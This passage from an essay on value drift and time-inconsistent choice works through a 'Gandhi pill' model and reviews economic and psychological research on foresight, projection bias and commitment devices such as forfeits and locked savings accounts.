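Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012), in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, found the same pattern in groups whose present decisions determine who will hold power later. They concluded that an arrangement is stable when the alternatives that enough members prefer to it are unstable. They also found that people often resist beneficial changes because of the further changes that would follow. Suppose the founders of a club would like to admit some local shopkeepers but would hate to open it to everyone. If the shopkeepers would vote for open membership once they were in, the founders will keep the club closed, even though both groups would be better off if the shopkeepers joined and the changes ended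 there.

The calculation has the same structure for the club and for Gandhi because in both cases a step determines whose ranking governs the next one. In the club, power passes to different people without anyone's values needing to change, while Gandhi keeps the power to decide but his values change. Acemoglu and his co-authors can identify all the stable arrangements only if preferences don't go round in a circle, a condition that would exclude someone like the self-torturer. Gandhi's selves disagree with one another, but each has an ordinary ranking from best to worst, so working backwards gives a definite result.

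*Re-evaluating De Tocqueville* (2015), a set of slides on social mobility and democracy, describes people in power who expect to become someone else. They care about their future selves, so they are willing to hand power to the kind of people they expect to be. They may also put off the handover and leave it to whoever next holds their position, which creates a conflict among future selves. In this model, worries about a slippery slope arise only when decision-makers give the future an intermediate weight, not a high one. In the pill model, the original Gandhi has no comparable reason to hand over the decision, however patient he is, because he cares about what his later selves do, not about whether they are satisfied by their own standards.

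### Learning to look ahead

Backward induction is demanding, and Hu and Zhou also consider how a naive agent might reach the same result. The agent observes how she actually behaves, then plans again assuming that her later selves will behave that way. She repeats this until her behavior matches her plan, which takes at most T − 1 rounds when there are T periods. Hu and Zhou use the number of rounds to measure how inconsistent her preferences are.

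Applied to the pills with d = 0.07, the procedure reaches the result of backward induction in four rounds.

| Round | What each self expects of later selves | Pills taken | Worth to the original Gandhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | They will stop at his own target | 100 | −900 |
| 1 | They will all take the next pill | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Anyone at 13 or below will refuse the next pill | 13 | −3.9 |
| 3 | Only a man at 13 will refuse | 0 | 0 |
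| 4 | Anyone at 7 or below, or at 13, will refuse | 7 | 2.1 |

In the first round, he sees that he has been taking every pill and concludes that taking the first one leads to taking all 100. He refuses it, which would be right if all his later selves were naive.

In the second round, every self up to 12 believes that the next one will refuse, so each thinks he can safely take one more pill. Together they go to 13, which the original Gandhi likes less than never having started. In the third round he refuses again, because one pill now seems to lead to 13. In the fourth he stops at 7, and every self chooses as it would under backward induction. His expectations are still wrong, because he thinks that anyone at 7 or below will refuse, but the selves at 1 to 6 all go on. Once he has seen them do so, his expectations are right, and another round changes nothing. Looking a little further ahead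 can make him worse off, as it does between the first round and the second.

This way of learning also requires that the agent can repeat the series. A gambler can watch himself break his own rules on many evenings. Gandhi can go through the pills only once, and his old values don't come back for a second attempt, so he would have to work through all four rounds in his head before taking the first pill.

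Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou (2019), in *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents*, use repeated reasoning of this kind to reach a consistent plan when the situation changes continuously and by chance. For example, a gambler may intend to leave the casino once he has won $1,000, but want to keep playing when he has. They call a stopping rule an equilibrium if another round of reasoning about later selves would leave it unchanged. They prove that repeated reasoning can reach every equilibrium if a single changing quantity, such as the gambler's wealth, describes the situation and the payoffs meet some mild conditions.

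Their paper also discusses the two extremes in the table, never stopping and never starting. Huang and colleagues report that Sebastian Ebert and Philipp Strack found both among gamblers who exaggerate small probabilities. At every level of wealth, a naive gambler of this kind can find some small chance of a large gain that he prefers to leaving, so he never leaves. A sophisticated one plans to stop at some upper or lower limit, but knows that as he nears the upper limit he will mostly see a small chance of a large loss. He knows he won't carry out the plan, so he never starts. These results depend on strong assumptions about how gamblers distort probabilities, and Huang and colleagues found that under other assumptions both kinds of gambler may start and later stop. The pill model is much simpler but also sensitive to its assumptions. At the break at d = 0.05, a modest change in them separates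 a man who stops at ten from one who never stops.

### Stopping early to forestall a later self

In the example with 100 pills, foresight led Gandhi to stop at seven pills instead of five, his own favourite point. Foresight can also make an agent stop before his favourite point. If only ten pills were on offer, with d still at 0.07, Gandhi would stop at four. After four pills he would like a fifth, but taking it would lead him to take all ten, and he would slightly prefer stopping at four to taking ten.

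Economists have studied stopping early in decisions about when to invest. In the standard theory, an investor can pay a fixed cost to start a project whose value goes up and down. Since he can't undo the investment, he does best to wait until the project is worth well over its cost, typically at least double. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, asked what happens if the investor gives extra weight to the present. They model him as a succession of selves, each lasting a random length of time and giving less weight to payoffs that arrive after it ends. When the project has a single payoff, sophisticated investors start it earliest, naive ones somewhat later, and investors with consistent preferences, as in the standard theory, last.

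A small example without the uncertainty shows why. Suppose a project pays 7 if an investor acts on Monday, 8 on Tuesday and 11 on Wednesday, and each day he multiplies any later payoff by 0.7. On Monday he values Wednesday's 11 at 7.7, more than the 7 available immediately. If he is naive, he waits, but on Tuesday he takes the 8 because he still values Wednesday's 11 at only 7.7. A sophisticated investor foresees on Monday that he would act on Tuesday. He values Tuesday's 8 at only 5.6 on Monday, so he takes the 7 immediately. An investor who weighted all three days equally would have waited for the 11.

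The sophisticated investor ends up furthest from the 11. Grenadier and Wang likewise observe of their own model that, if the consistent investor's choice is the standard, the naive investor's false belief in his future self brings him closer to it. Economists have no agreed way of judging the welfare of people whose preferences conflict over time, so this comparison depends on the standard chosen. With the pills, by contrast, naivety leads Gandhi to lose almost everything he cares about. The investor can act only once, so his mistake can't lead to further steps, whereas a naive Gandhi repeats the mistake at every pill, each time with values further from his original ones.

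The result also depends on how the project pays. When the money arrives as a stream over many years, both the naive and the sophisticated investor act later than a consistent one. They still have a reason to forestall their later selves, but most of the payoff arrives in periods to which they give less weight, which makes the project less attractive. Grenadier and Wang suggest that property developers who sell their buildings on completion will rush, while those who keep buildings and rent them out will be more cautious. They mention complaints that the first group had oversupplied suburban offices. This fits the theory but is weak support for it, since builders may overbuild for many other reasons. The investor's selves disagree because each gives extra weight to its own present, not because his values drift, so the model supports the general point about forestalling a later chooser but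 is little evidence about lasting changes in what someone cares about.

Chesterley studied a case in which the first step does change what a person wants, at least for a while. In his model, eating some chocolate turns a moderate "cold" self into a "hot" self that wants more. One piece might be best if the eating ended there. A cold self that foresees the change eats less than would otherwise be best, or none, while a naive one is repeatedly surprised by how much it eats. The hot self also looks ahead, and it eats more than would otherwise be best because stopping would bring back the cold self. More than one outcome may be possible, and which one occurs can depend on how optimistic each self is about the other.

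Chesterley then tested in a laboratory whether eating a first piece increases the appetite for more. He had some subjects eat a piece of chocolate before the experiment and looked at how much they indulged during it. He found some evidence of an effect among dieters, even when he had imposed the first piece on them, so it can't have come from their having already chosen to give in. He allows that the cause might be a temporary change in preferences, or something more like a one-time drawback of indulging, such as sticky fingers or a damaged self-image, that the first piece had already brought on.

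The experiment supports the model's starting assumption for one group of people. It didn't test the prediction that cold selves abstain too much in order to avoid the hot state, though many people who keep no biscuits in the house would find that plausible.

### An answer that depends on the last pill

Under Alexander's rule, each Gandhi welcomes up to five more pills and rejects any larger move. If each can foresee what later Gandhis will do, the stable stopping points are, oddly, six pills apart, counted back from the last pill.

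With 100 pills on offer, the lowest stable point is 4, so the original Gandhi takes four. If someone adds one more pill to the far end of the series, all the stable points move up by one, and he takes five. If someone adds another, the two lowest stable points become 0 and 6. If he took one pill, he would now go on to take six, one more than he can accept, so he takes none.

Gandhi will never come close to taking a hundred pills, and he doesn't care whether there is a 102nd. Yet its existence determines whether he earns $5 million or nothing. If he could bind himself perfectly, he would take five pills in all three cases.

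The model with gradually increasing harm is less erratic, though it has some of the same trouble.

| Pills on offer | Taken under Alexander's rule | Taken in the model with d = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 2 | 9 |
| 50 | 2 | 5 |
| 98 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 4 | 7 |
| 101 | 5 | 7 |
| 102 | 0 | 7 |

In the model, Gandhi takes seven pills whenever 99 or more are on offer. From the fifteenth pill on, his later selves don't mind harm, so none of them will stop before the end. Only selves near the beginning might stop, and once the end is bad enough to them, making it worse has little effect on what they do. Under Alexander's rule, by contrast, a Gandhi who has taken 90 pills is exactly as wary of a sixth further pill as the original Gandhi was. There are therefore selves who would stop all along the series, from the last pill to the first, and the stopping point keeps changing with the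 length of the series, however long it gets.

If the pills never ran out, backward induction would have nowhere to start. Alexander's rule would still require the stable points to be six apart, but the first could be at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Each of these six patterns is consistent, in that no self who expected it would want to depart from it. The original Gandhi would prefer the pattern that starts at 5, but his preference doesn't make his later selves expect it. Huang and colleagues also find that time-inconsistent stopping problems can have many equilibria. The selves then need a way to settle on the same one, and a Schelling point might provide it.

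Jin and Yang (2026), in *General Optimal Stopping without Time Consistency*, also show that the stopping point can depend on where the series ends. In their example, an agent can stop at any date from 0 up to a final one, and moving the final date from 4 to 5 makes the agent stop sooner. When the final date is 4, the self at date 2 would stop at once. The self at date 1 prefers that outcome to any other, so it waits, and the agent stops at date 2. When the final date is 5, the self at date 2 would rather hold out until the end. The self at date 1 dislikes that, so it stops immediately.

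Jin and Yang think it reasonable to expect that shortening a series from the end will never make an agent stop later, and they propose a different solution that meets this condition. Their agent continues to the latest point for which every self before it has some later option, no further than that point, that the self considers at least as good as stopping immediately. The agent never stops earlier than it would under backward induction. The solution also has the advantage of applying when time is continuous or has no end.

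When applied to the pills, however, the new rule leads Gandhi to take all 100. Both with d = 0.07 and under Alexander's rule, he thinks one more pill better than stopping at every step. After 7 pills, he goes on because he would prefer to end at 8, though his next self won't stop there and he values the actual end at −410. The new rule removes the sensitivity to the last pill by letting each self count on a stopping point that later selves won't respect. For the original Gandhi, the result is the same as naivety.

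The rule does better with the problems most of this mathematics addresses, in which the agent's taste for the reward stays the same and only its distance in time matters. Jin and Yang prove that for a broad class of such problems, in which people become more patient about delays that are further off, every self before the stopping point agrees that waiting for it is the best plan available up to then, so no self relies on a stop that won't happen. Jin and Yang leave open which solution is more reasonable in general, saying that this requires a criterion for comparing them. Huang and colleagues hold that models of time-inconsistent choice, with either kind of solution, mainly describe what different kinds of agent will do and are not meant to advise anyone on the best course of action.

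## Allowing for error in forecasting one's own values

In the pill model, Gandhi knew exactly how much each pill would weaken his concern about harm. Real agents have to estimate this, and planning for the average drift doesn't protect them. Suppose a naive Gandhi is equally likely to face a drift of 0.04 or 0.06 per pill. At the average, 0.05, he would stop at eight pills, an outcome worth 1.6 to the original Gandhi. At 0.04 the outcome is worth 2.1, but at 0.06 he takes all 100 pills and the outcome is worth −900. The expected value is therefore about −449.

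### Expecting to stay the same

For *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) surveyed more than 19,000 adults aged 18 to 68, most of them through the website of a French television show. Of these, 2,717 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. They also gave either the ratings they would have given ten years earlier or those they expected to give in ten years. The researchers then compared the forecasts of people of each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life.

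The forecasters expected less change than the older people remembered. The gap was smaller later in life but still present among people over 50. Quoidbach and colleagues found a similar gap for personality and for preferences such as a favourite kind of music or food.

The older people might have remembered more change than there had been. To check this for personality, the researchers used an American survey that had tested 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. Agreement, which is higher when there is less change, was 0.52 between the survey's two tests, 0.51 between remembered and current personality, and 0.65 between expected and current personality. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and expected too little. But the survey used a different questionnaire, and the researchers had no such check for values.

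Another difficulty, raised in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* (Jarrett, 2013), is that someone may expect to become either shyer or more outgoing without knowing which, so their best forecast is no change. The science writer David Berreby reported that the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg made a similar point about the questions on preferences. Suppose each of a person's five favourites has a 40% chance of changing. The best answer to each question is "the same", which adds up to a forecast of no changes, yet the chance that at least one will change is 92%.

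The study's supplement strengthens this objection. People answered the preference questions on a four-point scale from certainly the same to certainly different, and the researchers then reduced the answers to "same" or "different". On the full scale the effect was still statistically significant, but its coefficient was −0.06 instead of −0.19. The objection has less force against a separate survey, in which 1,163 people reported only how much they had changed or expected to change as a person. There too, people expected less change than older people reported.

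Gandhi knows which way the pills will push him, so he can't defend a forecast of no change on these grounds. But he has difficulty judging how far they will push him.

### Following the same people over time

In *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change*, Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky (2017) surveyed 155 college students twice, a year apart, and a separate group of 203 graduating students in May and again in September. Both times, the students rated their personality and values. In the first survey they also predicted their later ratings, and in the second they tried to recall their earlier ones.

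On average, the students changed 0.72 standard deviations more than they had predicted and 0.51 more than they remembered. The gap between predicted and remembered change was only 0.18. Comparing predictions with memories, as Quoidbach and colleagues mostly did, would therefore have missed most of the error.

Some of the measured change may not be real, since people whose values have not changed still give slightly different ratings on different days. The pattern appeared on a five-item test but not on a ten-item personality test, which gave more repeatable results.

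The students mostly failed to foresee decline. In the first group, those whose personality scores fell had predicted a rise of 3.6 points on a 100-point scale, but their scores dropped by 12.3. Those whose scores rose had predicted a gain of 7.7 points and gained 13.1. Sorting people by outcome exaggerates this contrast, because nobody knew in advance whether their score would rise or fall. Still, the results are a reason not to count on keeping a value one is proud of.

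Other evidence is less one-sided. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used three waves of an American survey, about nine years apart. Of 2,390 adults, 35.9% had expected too little change in their life satisfaction, 37.7% were accurate and 26.4% had expected too much. Younger adults tended to expect more improvement than they got. However, satisfaction is not a value, and people may find it easier to imagine a happier life than different priorities.

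The gap between memory and forecast also varies between cultures. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, Guo and Spina (2019) asked students in Britain and Macau to rate the same ten values. The British and Chinese students expected almost the same average shift over the next ten years (1.09 and 1.10 points), but the British students remembered a larger shift over the past ten (1.61 points, against 1.18). Guo and Spina attribute this to the past feeling closer to the Chinese students than to the British students. The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura also found cultural differences in data on about 5,000 Japanese and American adults.

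A person can also be right to expect less change in the future than they remember from the past. In *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits*, people aged 18 to 40 thought they had become more open over the past ten years but expected no further increase. That expectation fits earlier findings that openness rises until adolescence and then levels off until old age.

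Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026), in *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, asked 887 American adults how much various attributes change between the ages of 15 and 90. They compared the answers with surveys that had followed 166,971 people in four countries. The respondents rated the main personality traits among the attributes that change least, but in the surveys these traits changed about as much as self-esteem or life satisfaction, and sometimes more. An individual can't use this result to estimate how large their own error is likely to be, because respondents were judging people in general and the study compared which attributes change more than others.

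These studies give some reason to plan for more drift than one expects, though the evidence is better for personality than for values. None of them provides a correction factor that an agent could use.

People who pledge part of their income to charity, or who choose a career to help others, would provide a closer test. But the share who keep their pledge is hard to interpret. Those who lapse may be less likely to answer a follow-up survey, which would make the share look too high. Some will have stopped giving because they lost a job, or kept giving out of habit after they stopped caring. A change of values is a forecasting error only if the person expected to stay the same, so a researcher would need to record forecasts when people make the pledge. Wright and colleagues found that the average frequency of volunteering changes less over a lifetime than most attributes they tracked, but the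 average could stay steady while many individuals started or stopped.

### Projecting present tastes onto the future

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2000) argue in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* that people correctly foresee the direction in which their tastes will change but underestimate how much they will change. People's predictions therefore fall between what they want now and what they will want later.

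In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) tested this by offering free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each person chose a snack either just after lunch or late in the afternoon, when people are likely to be hungry, and was to receive it a week later at one of those same two times. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

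Loewenstein and colleagues report the results of a study in which Read and van Leeuwen had people choose a snack to eat later. Among people who were hungry and choosing for a time when they would be hungry, 78% picked an unhealthy snack. Among those who had just eaten and were choosing for a time when they would have just eaten, 26% did. The figure was 42% for people who were hungry but would have just eaten when the snack came, and 56% for people who had just eaten but would be hungry. So people took their future hunger into account, but their present hunger still influenced them. When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let everyone choose again, and present bias added a second error, with far more people taking an unhealthy snack.

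Loewenstein and colleagues describe another experiment, in which receiving a coffee mug changed what people wanted, as taking the pills does. At the University of Pittsburgh, 22 people predicted the price at which they would sell a mug once they owned it. They predicted $3.27 on average, but after receiving the mug they asked for $4.56 on average.

A simple version of projection bias can be written as

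predicted taste = (1 − α) · future taste + α · present taste,

where α is 0 for someone who forecasts perfectly and 1 for someone who expects no change. Suppose α is one half and the true drift in the pill model is 0.07. Each Gandhi knows how much he cares about harm now, but expects each further pill to weaken that concern by only 0.035. Otherwise he reasons backwards from the last pill without mistakes.

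The original Gandhi calculates that he will stop at six pills, which is worth 2.4 to him, so he starts. After six, he gives harm 58% of its original weight, not the 79% he expected. He now calculates that he will stop at 11 if he goes on, and he slightly prefers that to stopping now. His forecast keeps changing, and he stops at 13, an outcome worth −3.9 to the original Gandhi. With accurate forecasts he would have stopped at seven and gained 2.1. Foresight guarantees that starting is no worse than refusing only if he correctly predicts how his values will drift.

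Hunger passes within hours, but value drift may last. Loewenstein and colleagues believe that people also underestimate lasting changes, such as addiction or getting used to a higher standard of living. They acknowledge that the evidence on how people adapt to new circumstances is weaker, because researchers can't study it in a controlled laboratory and people may change how they use a happiness scale.

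Habits resemble drift more than hunger does, because doing something can make a person want to do it again. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy (2015), in *Naiveté, Projection Bias, and Habit Formation in Gym Attendance*, paid people to go to the gym. The participants still went more often after the payments stopped, but their earlier predictions had not allowed for this habit. They also greatly overestimated how often they would go.

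*Rational Habit Formation* (Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues, 2022) reports more foresight in a study of handwashing in India. The researchers gave households soap dispensers with sensors and told some households in advance that monitoring would begin later. These households washed their hands more even before monitoring began, apparently to build the habit. The two results are compatible because someone who starts early must expect a habit to form, but may still misjudge how strong it will be.

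### Later selves who don't calculate

An agent who can forecast their later values still has to forecast how their later selves will reason. Shefrin objects that people don't make decisions the way the sophisticated agent does, who reasons like a player in a game against their later selves. He argues that this model assumes people can do slow, deliberate reasoning quickly and without effort. He prefers a model that he and Richard Thaler published in 1981, in which a far-sighted "planner" and an impulsive "doer" conflict within one person at the same time. He thinks the evidence on present bias fits that model better.

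The sophisticated agent looks unrealistic as a description of how people choose. In the pill model with a drift of 0.07, the man at seven stops only because he has worked out that one more pill would lead him to 13. Few people would reason that way with a pill and a million dollars in front of them.

As advice, part of the model survives. Someone who has broken the same resolution five times can conclude that a sixth attempt will probably fail, without solving a game. But they shouldn't rely on a stopping point that only a careful reasoner would respect. Suppose there is a probability p that the man at seven acts on impulse and then slides to 100. Starting without a bond is worth

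2.1 · (1 − p) − 900 · p

to the original Gandhi. This is positive only if p is below about 0.23%, so he would need to be more than 99.7% sure of the man at seven.

Shefrin's alternative also models temptation more than drift. If the doer wants another pill, the planner can object, but after enough drift the planner may want it too.

### Leaving room for good reasons

A binding commitment that protects against impulsive later selves also removes the flexibility that Strotz thought people were reluctant to give up. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos (2006) asked what form a commitment should take when an agent needs protection from temptation but also expects to learn something useful.

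Suppose a consumer can restrict in advance how his later self divides money between immediate spending and saving. He knows he will be tempted to overspend, but he doesn't know how urgent his needs will be. A medical bill might give him a good reason to spend more. He can't write a rule that depends on the true urgency, because only his later self will know it, and that self has an incentive to exaggerate.

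The best set of permitted choices always includes a minimum level of saving. The later self can be left free to save any amount above that minimum if, roughly, the probability of a need doesn't fall too steeply as needs become more urgent. This condition becomes stricter as the temptation to spend gets stronger. If it fails, the consumer may do better by also forbidding some intermediate amounts of saving, which pushes some people with modest needs to save more but pushes others to spend more.

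Drift only makes Gandhi want more pills, so his commitment can cap them at five and leave him free to take fewer. If he later wants fewer than five, drift can't be the reason, and he has probably learned something that his original self would want him to act on.

If the pills prove twice as harmful as Gandhi had thought, five are worth 0 by his original values. A bond that requires exactly five would still hold him to that number, but one that allows up to five lets him stop earlier. With a drift of 0.07, even a naive Gandhi would refuse the fourth pill, and three are worth 1.2. If the harm is as he expected, he loses nothing by being free to stop early, because he takes all five anyway.

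Amador and his co-authors proved their result for a consumer who overweights the present, not for someone whose values drift. The argument for leaving one side without a limit still applies when values drift in a known direction. If an agent's values might drift either way, stopping early could also be a sign of drift, and the agent might need a limit on each side.

### What an escape clause is worth

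A firm limit is a bigger disadvantage when the later self has a good reason to exceed it. Suppose the pills prove only half as harmful as expected. The best total is then ten pills, which is worth 5 to the original Gandhi. If he has bound himself to stop at five pills, he gets 3.75, which is 1.25 less.

He could add an escape clause that lets him take up to ten if the harm proves to be half as large. If he thinks there is a one in five chance of this, the clause is worth 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25 to him, or $250,000. Raising the limit from five to six without the clause would gain him only 0.01 on average.

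But a later Gandhi might use the clause without good reason and then keep going. If the harm is as large as the original Gandhi expected, a full slide takes him from 2.5 to −900, a loss of 902.5. The clause is worth having only if the probability of this is below 0.25/902.5, or about 1 in 3,600, and few people could claim to be that sure of their future behavior.

The answer changes when the worst outcome is milder. In the table, only the number of pills on offer varies.

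| Pills on offer | Worth of taking them all | Loss compared with stopping at five | Highest acceptable chance of a full slide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 2.5 | 10% |
| 20 | −20 | 22.5 | 1.1% |
| 50 | −200 | 202.5 | 0.12% |
| 100 | −900 | 902.5 | 0.03% |

Gandhi can accept a one-in-ten chance of misusing the clause if only ten pills are on offer. Someone who might spend too much on a holiday can therefore leave more room for exceptions than someone who might become addicted to a drug, even if both trust themselves equally.

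Gandhi can make a severe worst case milder by limiting the exception itself. If the clause raises the limit to ten and he can enforce the new limit as firmly as the old one, he loses at most 2.5 by misusing it, even with 100 pills on offer. He needs this second limit even if he uses the clause honestly. With a drift of 0.07 and half the expected harm, a naive Gandhi with no limit would still take all 100 pills, an outcome worth −400 by his original values.

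Gandhi also has to decide what should trigger the clause. After five pills he gives harm only 65% of its original weight, so it will seem smaller to him whether or not it is, which makes his own impression poor evidence. The original Gandhi would do better to choose a measure in advance, such as the number of people he has injured by the fifth pill, and have someone who has taken no pills do the counting. The measure doesn't have to be perfect. If it wrongly triggers the clause 5% of the time and the second limit holds at ten, the average loss from these mistakes is 0.125, half of what the clause is worth. If a wrong trigger removed every limit and he slid to 100, the same error rate would produce an average loss of about 45.

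## Binding by penalties and removed options

A cap on the pills is useful only if Gandhi keeps to it. When he reaches the cap, he must stand to lose more by exceeding it than he would gain.

### How strong a bond has to be

In the pill model with d = 0.07, a Gandhi who has taken five pills gives harm 65% of its original weight, and his favourite total is now eight. He values eight pills at 3.84 and his present five at 3.375, so a penalty smaller than about 0.47 won't stop him from going on to eight. The table gives the equivalent figure for other limits, assuming each self expects to stop at its own favourite total.

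| Limit | Favourite total of the self who reaches it | What that self gains by breaking the limit | Worth of the limit to the original Gandhi, if it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 0.62 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.47 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 9 | 0.39 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.40 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 11 | 0.49 | 1.6 |

Suppose the most Gandhi can put up is $420,000, or 0.42. That is too little to enforce a limit of five pills but enough to enforce a limit of six, which is worth only 0.1 less to him, so six is the best limit he can enforce. Choosing a stricter limit for safety would be a mistake. After four pills, he would be three short of his favourite total and would see little harm in taking one or two more, so he would need a bigger penalty to stop him than he would after six.

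If Gandhi sets the limit at five anyway, the bond makes things worse. A naive Gandhi who has taken five pills pays the forfeit and goes on to take all 100. A far-sighted one knows he will stop at seven, which he values at 0.44 more than stopping at five, so he pays too. In the far-sighted case, the original Gandhi gets 2.1 − 0.42 = 1.68, compared with 2.1 without the bond.

A charge for every extra pill works better than a single forfeit. The man at five gains 0.285 from the sixth pill and less from each one after it, so a charge of 0.29 per pill stops him. If he slips, a single forfeit gives him no further reason to hold back once he has paid it, but a per-pill charge still applies to the next pill. That charge is enough to stop him at six, seven or eight pills, but not at nine.

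Gandhi must choose the size of the forfeit in advance by forecasting his drift. If he expects half the true drift, as in the example of projection bias, he calculates that the man at five will gain only 0.09 by going on. A forfeit of $100,000 looks ample to him, but it is less than a quarter of what he needs.

### The currency of a forfeit

The forfeit also has to be something the later self still minds losing. Suppose that instead of putting up money, Gandhi has a rich friend promise to fund a violent gang if Gandhi takes a sixth pill. He would lose nothing himself, and the threat would not hold him to a limit of five. The harm would count as 0.6 to the original Gandhi, which looks like more than enough, but as only 0.39 to him after five pills, so he would take the sixth. The same threat fails at every limit in the table. To hold a limit of five, the harm would have to count as about 0.72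 to the original Gandhi.

Gandhi values money the same however many pills he takes, so a cash stake of 0.6 is still worth 0.6 to him after five. He can do better by naming a peace charity as the recipient. Suppose he stakes 0.65, and the original Gandhi values the good the charity would do with it at 0.2. Losing the stake would be a net loss of 0.45 to him. After five pills, he values the same good at only 0.13, so the net loss would be 0.52. This stake deters Gandhi more as his values change, and if he does lose it, the original Gandhi minds less.

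### Removing the option

A forfeit is one of several ways to bind oneself. These differ in what a person gives up and how easily their later self can get out.

| Bond | Example | Cost to someone who keeps the plan | Way out for a later self | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed option | Savings locked until a chosen date | No access to the money, even for a good reason | Only an exception agreed at the start | The bank |
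| Forfeit | A deposit that a smoker loses by failing a nicotine test | Lost interest and the risk of an unfair result | Pay the price | Whoever holds the deposit |
| Third party | A relative who keeps the bank card | Dependence on someone else's judgment | Persuade the relative | The relative |
| Delay | A phone limit that takes a day to change | A short wait | Wait | Software |
| Self-set deadline | An early due date for an essay | The chance that the work would get easier | Accept the penalty for lateness, if there is one | A teacher or employer |

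Removing an option avoids the problem of deciding how large a penalty should be, because the later self can't choose that option at all. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested this with a rural bank in the Philippines. Clients could open an account that paid ordinary interest but allowed no withdrawals until they reached a date or savings amount they had chosen. The bank offered it to 710 randomly selected clients, and 202 of them, or 28%, opened one. After a year, average savings in the group that received the offer, including those who declined it, had risen by 81 percentage points more than in the control group, a difference of 411 pesos, or about $8.

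The account had an escape clause that let a client withdraw early with a hospital bill, a relative's death certificate or official proof of having moved away. No client used it in the first six months. Gandhi's own escape clause needs similar outside evidence.

The lock stopped clients from withdrawing money but did not make them deposit more, and half of them made no deposit after the opening one. Of the 62 who had chosen to lock their savings until they reached a set amount, only six reached it within a year, and the others' money stayed locked. Ashraf and colleagues note that a client could get around this rule by borrowing the missing sum for five minutes, reaching the goal and withdrawing everything, though they saw no sign that anyone had done so.

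### Forfeits in practice

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) worked with the same bank to offer smokers an account whose balance they would forfeit if they didn't quit. Smokers who signed up paid money in for six months and were then due to take a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money, without interest, to those who passed, and gave it to charity if a smoker failed or didn't take the test. Of the 781 smokers offered the account, 83 (11%) signed up. The rate was about 12% where the bank sent someone to collect weekly deposits and about 4% where clients had to bring the money in themselves.

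Two thirds of those who signed failed the test. Giné and colleagues tested the whole sample again after a year, with a day or two's notice and no deposits at stake. But people who had been offered the contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, in which 9% to 15% had stopped smoking.

This is a large effect for an offer that nine in ten smokers turned down, and the contract itself can't explain all of it. In the largest recruitment wave, among smokers who took the test, the pass rate was 5 points higher in the group offered the contract than in the control group. The smokers who signed contributed only about 3 points to their group's pass rate. Even if none of them would have quit without the contract, the other 2 points must come from chance or from the offer affecting people who declined it. Giné and colleagues mention the latter as a possibility.

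The contract also let later selves decide how strong the bond would be. Nine in ten clients opened the account with the minimum of 50 pesos, about $1, and the stake grew only if they kept depositing money. Those who passed the six-month test had deposited 1,080 pesos on average, compared with 277 for those who failed. The larger stakes may have kept people from smoking, or people who were already smoking again may have seen no point in adding to money they would lose. Either way, Gandhi should hand over his whole stake before taking the first pill.

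*When Commitment Fails* (John 2018) uses a model of saving to explain why someone would choose a penalty that is too small. Suppose a woman earns 100 a week and wants a roof repair that costs 160 and is worth 200 to her. She must save 60 this week. Next week she would then have a repair worth 200 instead of 100 to spend, a gain of 100. If she gives next week half the weight of this one, that gain counts as 50, so she spends the 60. A penalty of just over 10 for spending it would make her save.

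If she understands this a week ahead, she chooses that penalty and saves. If she expects to give the following week a weight of 0.55, she thinks a penalty a little above 5 will be enough. She signs the contract, spends the money anyway and pays the penalty. If she expects a weight above 0.6, she doesn't think she needs a contract, so she pays no penalty. The contract hurts people who know they have a problem but underestimate it. People with the most severe problem may avoid the contract if they understand how severe their problem is, because they would need a large penalty and might have to pay it after losing their income through no fault of their own.

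John tested the idea with 913 people in low-income areas of Mindanao. Everyone drew up a savings plan for a large expense, such as school fees. John offered a random half of them the option to make the plan binding, with fixed instalments and a penalty they set themselves, and 27% accepted. By the date of the planned expense, people offered this option had an average of 429 pesos more in the bank than those who were not. A locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had tested added only 148 pesos, though 42% of those offered it accepted.

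But 55% of the people who had made their instalments binding defaulted and paid penalties of 150 to 300 pesos. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, puts the loss at one to two days' wages. More than half of the defaults came straight after the opening deposit, while most of the other clients completed their plans. John takes this as evidence that the defaults were not due to bad luck, which would have struck people at every stage. Clients who seemed to understand their own inconsistency were less likely to sign up, chose higher penalties if they did, and defaulted less. This fits the theory, although self-knowledge was measured indirectly, by combining a test for inconsistent choices with people's own reports of temptation.

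John also compared how often people in other studies kept their commitments. Only 20% of people who had placed commercial bets on losing weight won them, and the average stake was $143. In contrast, data-entry workers who had chosen a contract that halved their pay on days when they missed a target met it 97% of the time. Their penalty was large, the experimenters had fixed its size, and the workers had chosen cautious targets. The pill model implies that someone whose stake might be too small should choose this combination, although the 97% figure overstates the contract's effect because some workers would have met their targets without a penalty.

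### Delays and deadlines

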